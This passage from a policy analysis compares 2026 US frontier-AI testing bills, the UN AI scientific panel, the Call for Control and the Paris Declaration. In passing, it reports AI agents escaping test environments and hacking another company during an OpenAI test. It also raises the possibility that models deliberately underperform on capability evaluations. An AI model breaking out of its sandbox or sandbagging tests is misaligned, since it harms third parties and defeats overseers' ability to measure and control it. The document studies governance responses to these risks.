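By then FRONTIER was competing with other proposals. On 2 December Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act. Schiff introduced his MONITOR Act the next day. According to his news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the act is meant to oversee the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

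All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and require outside evaluation of frontier models. The table compares them, based mainly on Hashim and colleagues' account and the sponsors' descriptions.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
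| What a bad result can lead to | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | The Commerce Secretary can block a release, and violations carry civil penalties | The developer does not get the approval it needs to release the model |
| State law | Overrides only weaker state laws | States can adopt stronger protections | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

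Speed and independence both matter in choosing a tester. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues in a release reproduced by Capitol Releases that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that the government should rely on a competitive market of verifiers. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. To limit this problem, the July version of FRONTIER required rules on conflicts of interest and verifiers' funding.

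Government testers depend on Congress for their funding, rather than on developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on another federal proposal, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government assessment of so few companies could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. It also warns that mandatory testing is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new releases. The centre's allocation of about $10 million a year makes this a serious concern.

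Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, the developer needs approval before release, so a government delay holds up the release unless the law provides otherwise. If the government instead has a power to block releases, the developer can presumably go ahead unless the government stops it.

Suppose five companies each want to release four models a year, and the testers can examine only 12 of the 20. Under the licensing system, the other eight would still be waiting at the end of the year, so the companies would have a strong reason to lobby for more testers, though they would also press the testers to hurry. Under the power to block, those eight would reach the public untested, and the shortage of testers would not hurt the companies.

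Late rules are another danger. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the new regulator 180 days for each of three sets of rules, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Without rules for licensing verifiers, no one could be licensed to carry out the audits that the law required of developers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill created the regulator in a single line among its definitions while giving it a long list of regulations to write.

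The SAFE AI Act deals with part of this problem by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, government testing would probably start around September 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest weakness because AI is advancing so fast.

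They nevertheless judge it the strongest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. The earlier tests matter because a company can use an unreleased model to do AI research, and because the agents that escaped in the summer were still being tested. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people or companies, which fairly describes the summer's incidents.

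The draft would also let CAISI limit how quickly a model's capabilities may grow and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. No earlier bill had dealt directly with the pace of development, according to Hashim and colleagues.

None of the three bills, as described, contains a full trigger. The SAFE AI Act comes closest because it would require models to meet government safety standards, and a test could show that a model had failed one, but the Secretary would still decide whether to block the model. FRONTIER leaves even more to judgement because a verifier can report a serious danger without a federal limit to compare it with. This discretion is useful because officials cannot list every dangerous finding in advance, but it also means that the same test result could stop a model under one administration and not under the next.

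### What moved lawmakers

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act mainly cited incidents. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer mentions recent incidents and expert warnings, and Maloy argues that developers should be able to show they have done the necessary work. None of them cites a finding by CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute.

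California's government gave similar reasons for mandatory independent testing. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws, and he published their proposals on 18 November. The announcement cited the escapes from test environments and companies' efforts to automate AI research.

The June draft came before OpenAI's disclosure, so incidents cannot explain it. Mythos is a better explanation. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the model's cyber capabilities were a reason to back the bill. This is the clearest link between evidence about a model's capabilities and a federal proposal for mandatory testing, though the evidence came from the developer's announcement as well as outside tests. The link to shared evaluation is weaker, because the British institute tested Mythos under its own arrangements with Anthropic, not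 in a joint exercise by the Network.

The sponsors' statements do not mention government evaluations, but the evaluations may still have had some influence. Press releases are short, and a politician is more likely to mention a break-in than a success rate. Lawmakers and their staff may also have relied on technical advice without naming it publicly. Still, if the evaluations had produced clear evidence that a law was needed, the sponsors would probably have cited it.

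Elections seem to have affected the terms of the bills more than their existence. On 3 November Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. These results are a poor measure of support for testing, because a voter worried about electricity bills and one worried about losing control of AI could give the same answer.

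The election made Trahan less dependent on a Republican partner, and two weeks later she published a version of FRONTIER that protected stronger state laws. But some of the change came before the vote, since she and Obernolte had already narrowed their draft's preemption of state laws in July after criticism.

Warnings from inside the companies had their most explicit effect on another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI development deliberately. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill "responds directly" to that statement. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves. This programme would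 measure the pace of development without providing the requested means to control it, though negotiators would need such measurements before they could set a limit.

Companies' formal proposals varied. OpenAI supported FRONTIER. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and feared that passing it would use up the political opportunity for a stronger law. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published stricter proposals. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they included independent tests with government power to block a model, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

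Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, was not satisfied with Amodei's proposals and said that laws were better than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Companies that ask for regulation may therefore help put a bill on the agenda and also influence how far it goes. Bogen's centre warned in a September paper that companies could capture the audit system or use its requirements to keep out smaller competitors.

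### Voluntary testing as an alternative to a law

The Trump administration offered voluntary testing as an alternative to regulation. The June order invited reviews but ruled out licences, and the September accord relied on companies' promises. MeriTalk reports that Trump repeatedly rejected calls for further AI regulation and preferred industry commitments.

As with the American acid-rain programme, the government answered demands for limits with something less. But the Reagan administration said it could not decide on controls until the science was better, while Trump objected to regulation itself. No result from the voluntary reviews would have committed him to signing a law, and he would probably have opposed one even without the reviews.

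Voluntary testing may also have made a compulsory system easier to imagine. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, the reviews already worked rather like the licences that the June order disclaimed. Developers would then have less to lose from a statute, which could give them fixed procedures and a right to appeal. In Congress, supporters of mandatory testing, including Schiff in October and Jacobs in November, argued for a law by pointing to the weakness of voluntary arrangements.

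The three federal bills still face difficult odds. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require about 30 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor.

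State governments may act sooner. California's 2025 law, SB 53, omitted independent evaluation, but Newsom has since signed a bill that creates a framework for independent verification organisations. Under the November recommendations, which go further, the state would set baseline standards and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. It could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to build new AI. The legislature has not yet adopted these proposals. If it does, and no federal law overrides them, California could require independent tests of frontier models before the federal government does.

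## International agreements on AI evaluation, 2026

In 2026 governments also sought international agreement on AI evaluation. The United Nations set up a scientific panel. In September, 22 leaders called for mandatory testing, and in Paris in November a smaller group of governments and companies promised a common evaluation framework. None of these efforts produced a binding rule. The United States and China, whose companies develop most of the leading models, signed neither the September text nor the November one.

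### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly voted to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which an earlier UN advisory body had recommended creating. At the panel's first meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres told the members that the advisory body's work had been "policy-oriented" while theirs was scientific (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel can report that a safeguard fails, for example, but governments have to decide whether to require a better one.

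The Group of Scientific Experts had a similar division of labour. It designed a seismic network but did not decide how much uncertainty a test ban could tolerate. However, the Group worked on a single problem, for a treaty that governments had long discussed. The AI panel's mandate ranges from frontier models to AI's effects on economies, human rights and peace, and there is no draft treaty that would use its results.

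Members serve in a personal capacity, under conflict-of-interest safeguards, and work independently of every government, company and institution, including the UN. They can therefore avoid the line-by-line bargaining that made the IPCC's conclusions vaguer. But a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it. The International Court of Justice could rely on the IPCC's reports partly because governments had accepted them.

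Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the panel's secretariat, and two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, help staff it, so existing UN organisations bear at least part of the cost. Guterres promised the panel full UN support but did not announce fixed government contributions like those EMEP's members owe.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and it also describes the evidence dilemma. According to the Kenyan broadcaster Capital FM, the panel added that AI's benefits would spread unequally unless governments invested in institutions and skills. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs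 the panel with Maria Ressa, said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

Bengio had also led the International AI Safety Report, which described the same dilemma earlier in the year, so the two assessments are not fully independent. The UN panel's main contribution may be its membership, which includes experts from all five UN regions. Wider participation helped the IPCC persuade governments that distrusted science from a few rich countries to consider its findings.

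Guterres welcomed the report by saying that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". Rishi Sunak had used much the same argument in 2023 as a reason not to legislate yet. Guterres instead concluded that leaders should act together without delay because waiting was becoming more harmful. The panel has no mandate to settle that disagreement, since how much understanding a law requires is a policy question.

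The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting, opened in Geneva five days after the report appeared. Its first co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. The UN intended the report to give delegates a common scientific starting point, but they had little time to study it before the meeting.

The report had little visible influence on the two agreements that followed. The leaders who signed the September text mention warnings from scientists in general. The Paris signatories list five earlier efforts as groundwork for their declaration. These include a UN Security Council meeting and the September text, but not the panel or the Dialogue. The list is not exhaustive, but an agreement about evaluation would have been a natural place to cite a scientific panel.

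The panel published its first thematic brief, on loss of human control, on 21 September. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and the brief warned that safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Such briefs let the panel respond to events between annual reports, much as special reports and technical papers did for the IPCC.

According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, Guterres invited outside experts, including staff of AI developers and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work. The panel needs their help because developers hold much of the evidence about how their models behave. The panel's first full assessment is due in 2027, in time for the second Dialogue, to be held in New York that May.

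### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On the day of the panel's brief, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal to companies and governments. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21 and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

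The leaders first call on companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. A company that makes such testing mandatory for its own staff can later drop the requirement. Only a government can make it a legal duty, and the leaders did not promise to do so in their own countries.

The leaders then ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Their third and most ambitious request is that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds". Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body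 to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's inspectors check nuclear material under agreements that states have already accepted, whereas the leaders ask states only to consider building a similar body for AI.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call sets no thresholds and creates no agency or testing regime. Governments would have to negotiate all of these. Even then, crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting but not necessarily to limits on the model. The Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides likewise obliged governments to start new talks without committing them to particular further cuts.

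The panel probably did not prompt the Call, since its brief came out on the same day. Støre said he was responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies, and the Call cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and into real-world systems. The panel and the leaders were probably reacting to the same events.

Some campaigners saw the Call as a distraction from enforcement. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and hold developers liable. Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, welcomed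 the leaders' attention but wanted every country to immediately introduce licences and legal liability and halt the most dangerous work.

Both men describe a way regulation could be delayed, but the Call itself is weak evidence that this is happening. The leaders did not ask anyone to postpone national laws until a global institution exists, and the European Commission had gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act only seven weeks earlier. The objection would be stronger if a signatory later cited the international talks as its reason for shelving a bill or not enforcing a law.

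The main obstacle to a global institution was the absence of the two leading AI powers. Aguirre reports that President Trump told the UN the next day that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. American and Chinese officials were discussing a separate channel for raising concerns about AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Such a channel could help in an emergency without giving outside evaluators access to models.

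### How the Paris Declaration differs

Seven weeks after the Call, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Declaration. In the Call, leaders had told companies what to do, whereas in Paris some of the companies made commitments themselves. The table compares the main clauses.

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies should make testing before deployment mandatory and allow independent evaluation | Developers will support independent evaluation where they consider it appropriate and proportionate |
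| Evaluators' access | Enough to assess the risks | Consistent with existing practices and arrangements |
| Common methods | Governments should coordinate standards | Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
| Publication of results | General request for transparency | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a public repository |
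| Serious incidents | Governments should share reports | Signatories will share information and explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Shutting models down | Not covered | Developers will be able to stop models under their control, including during training and internal use |
| Liability | Not covered | Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage |
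| International institution | UN members should explore creating one | Not covered |
| Capability thresholds | The institution would convene states when AI crosses them | Not covered |

The Paris signatories were more specific about what they could do soon, but they left out the institution and the thresholds and weakened the wording on tests before release. A broader commitment partly compensates for this. The text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs commits the signatories to ensuring "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, subject to independent evaluation and to oversight by those authorities.

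That commitment requires different things in different countries. The EU's AI Act already imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models, so there the declaration repeats an existing legal obligation. In a country without such standards, companies may have nothing to comply with. If more legislatures adopt standards, companies' earlier promise to follow them could make it slightly harder for them to oppose the first rules, but it would add little once those rules were law.

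The public repository, the clearest addition to shared evaluation, could hold test results, benchmarks and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If results were in a standard format, an official in a country without a testing institute could check whether two laboratories had given a model the same number of attempts. The signatories also recognise that the Network of AI institutes can help make methods comparable and available to more countries.

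If evaluators publish their test questions, developers can train models on them, and a high score might then show that a model had memorised the answers. Evaluators could keep some questions secret and publish only their methods and results, but outsiders would find those results harder to verify. The signatories have not said who will decide which findings are too sensitive to publish, or how a researcher could challenge that decision.

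Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees of AI companies. Casper and colleagues recommended such channels and incident reporting, among other process rules, as ways to produce evidence. Paris has made neither binding, but a government could introduce both through national law without waiting for the common framework.

### Who signed in Paris

Published lists of the signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Stanciuc lists ten companies, adding Sakana AI, but only six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

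The Dutch government's list may be longer because it counts all the countries that took part in the meeting as signatories. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that leaders from eight countries besides France took part, which accounts for all nine on the Dutch list, but it names the same six signatories as Stanciuc. The other three governments may instead have endorsed the text later, since it remained open for others to join.

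Five of the six undisputed government signatories, all except France, had also signed the Call. Fifteen of the Call's original 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Singapore and Australia, are on neither version of the Paris list. Al Bayan noted that the EU had no official representative among the participants, although some of its members signed.

Britain's disputed signature matters more than most because Britain runs the best-funded AI institute. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British government confirmed Prime Minister Andy Burnham's participation, and that he proposed sharing the institute's expertise. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also supported more technical exchanges but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A government with that view could still share test methods, but it would have a reason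 to resist a common limit.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States at the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies that signed develop several of the most capable models, so the framework could still produce useful results.

### Whether the declaration lacks teeth

The French AI safety group CeSIA said after the meeting that the declaration lacked enforcement power, Stanciuc reports. The text gives some support to the group's earlier fear that companies would circumvent voluntary principles. A developer can decide that an outside evaluation would be disproportionate, and no authority named in the declaration can overrule that decision. Libnanews reports that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions.

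The signatories' case rests largely on speed and participation. They call for "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the meeting, said that everyone had made commitments on better independent evaluation, better sharing of warnings about serious incidents, and developers' responsibility. President Stubb welcomed the presence of company leaders. A treaty with sanctions would take longer to negotiate, and some of these companies might have stayed away from talks about penalties. LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation, was among the research groups that supported the declaration.

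CeSIA has the better argument about enforcement, but the declaration could still help if it changes what evaluators can see. The signatories could show that it has by filling the repository and giving evaluators more access than they had before November. Without a timetable, it is hard to say when a lack of progress would count as failure.

In a modest early follow-up on 12 November, the British and Norwegian ministers responsible for AI agreed to explore closer cooperation between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* mentions sharing good practice in testing and exchanging knowledge of advanced systems' capabilities and risks, but gives neither body a right to test a model.

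### How evaluators can lose access

The UK AI Security Institute had already seen how easily voluntary access to models can be lost. In September 2026, according to news reports, US officials asked developers to withhold models from the institute. It was publicly promised renewed access in October. Its staff and methods were as good as before, but they could not test a model without access to it.

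Debates about access usually focus on a developer's own reasons for refusing, such as protecting trade secrets or meeting a release date. The September reports suggest that even a willing developer may have to consider its government's wishes. Officials might worry that an unreleased model able to find unknown weaknesses in software was too sensitive to share, even with an ally. Since access was voluntary, a developer that withheld the model at their request would not have broken any British law.

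A short interruption in access can prevent evaluators from finishing their tests before a model is released. Suppose a developer plans to release a model four weeks after finishing it, and evaluators need two weeks to test it. If they lose access for the first three weeks, they have one week left and must either drop half their tests or ask the developer to wait. They can still test the model after its release, but that is too late to inform the decision to release it.

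Earlier evaluation programmes were less exposed to this problem. Seismometers can detect underground explosions in other countries, and EMEP's stations can measure pollution downwind of a neighbour's power stations. A government could hide details but could not keep seismic waves or sulphur from crossing its border. Evaluators have no comparable way to observe an AI model from outside before its release. After release, they can use the public interface, or download the model if its developer allows it.

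The Paris Declaration would not have prevented the September interruption. The United States did not sign it, the developers promised only access consistent with existing arrangements, and the governments did not promise to refrain from blocking access. A stronger agreement could require governments to let their companies share models with approved institutes abroad, with a narrow exception for security and a deadline for resolving disputes. It would protect evaluators only if the developers' home countries joined.

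### What earlier programmes had and Paris lacks

The table checks the declaration for four features of earlier environmental programmes and lists proposals that could supply them for AI.

| Feature | Earlier example | In the Paris Declaration | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to fund the programme | EMEP's members owe yearly contributions | Absent | The Call asks for wider access to expertise but names no payer |
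| Compulsory data | Parties to the climate convention must report their emissions | Developers promise to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks, but have no legal duty to do so | The Call asks for mandatory tests and sufficient access |
| Trigger | The Sofia Protocol came close by setting a date for new talks | Absent | The Call suggests convening states at capability thresholds |
| Way to tighten the rules | Parties to the ozone treaty can adjust limits by majority vote | Absent | The Call's institution could set standards, but the leaders proposed no voting rule |

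The declaration includes only one of the four, compulsory data, and makes it voluntary. Funding would be the least controversial to add, because governments can pay for a laboratory without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. EMEP's formula also made payments predictable, whereas the Paris text sets no dedicated budget for the repository or common methods. If only Britain and a few other countries pay for tests, they will decide which risks get attention.

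The capability thresholds in the Call are the closest thing to a trigger, but they need much more detail. Negotiators would have to agree on the task, the tools a model may use, the number of attempts, who runs the test, and what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

Suppose states had to meet whenever a model completed a certain cyberattack in at least 30 per cent of attempts. If evaluators made only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 20 per cent would trigger a meeting about 32 per cent of the time, and a model with a true rate of 40 per cent would fail to trigger one about 17 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, each of these errors would occur less than 2 per cent of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the model is not deliberately underperforming.

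An occasional false alarm would do little harm if it led only to a meeting, but it would be expensive if it forced a company to withdraw a product. Governments could therefore start with a low threshold for talks and require stronger evidence for a ban. This would let them use imperfect tests without treating the results as precise.

Under other proposals, governments could add legal force without waiting for a UN institution. The licences Aguirre wants would require companies to show that a system is safe both before developing it and before releasing it, and governments could keep companies that did not comply out of their markets. A government with a large market could apply this rule to foreign developers, but excluding them would not stop dangerous work inside their laboratories.

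Burnham hopes to conclude his Manchester Compact in 2027 at the G20, which includes the United States and China, the governments most notably absent from the 2026 texts. Negotiators would still need to settle who pays, who gets access to models, and which test results oblige governments to act. Trump's rejection of international AI governance makes those questions harder to settle, even if the United States is willing to keep cooperating on test methods.
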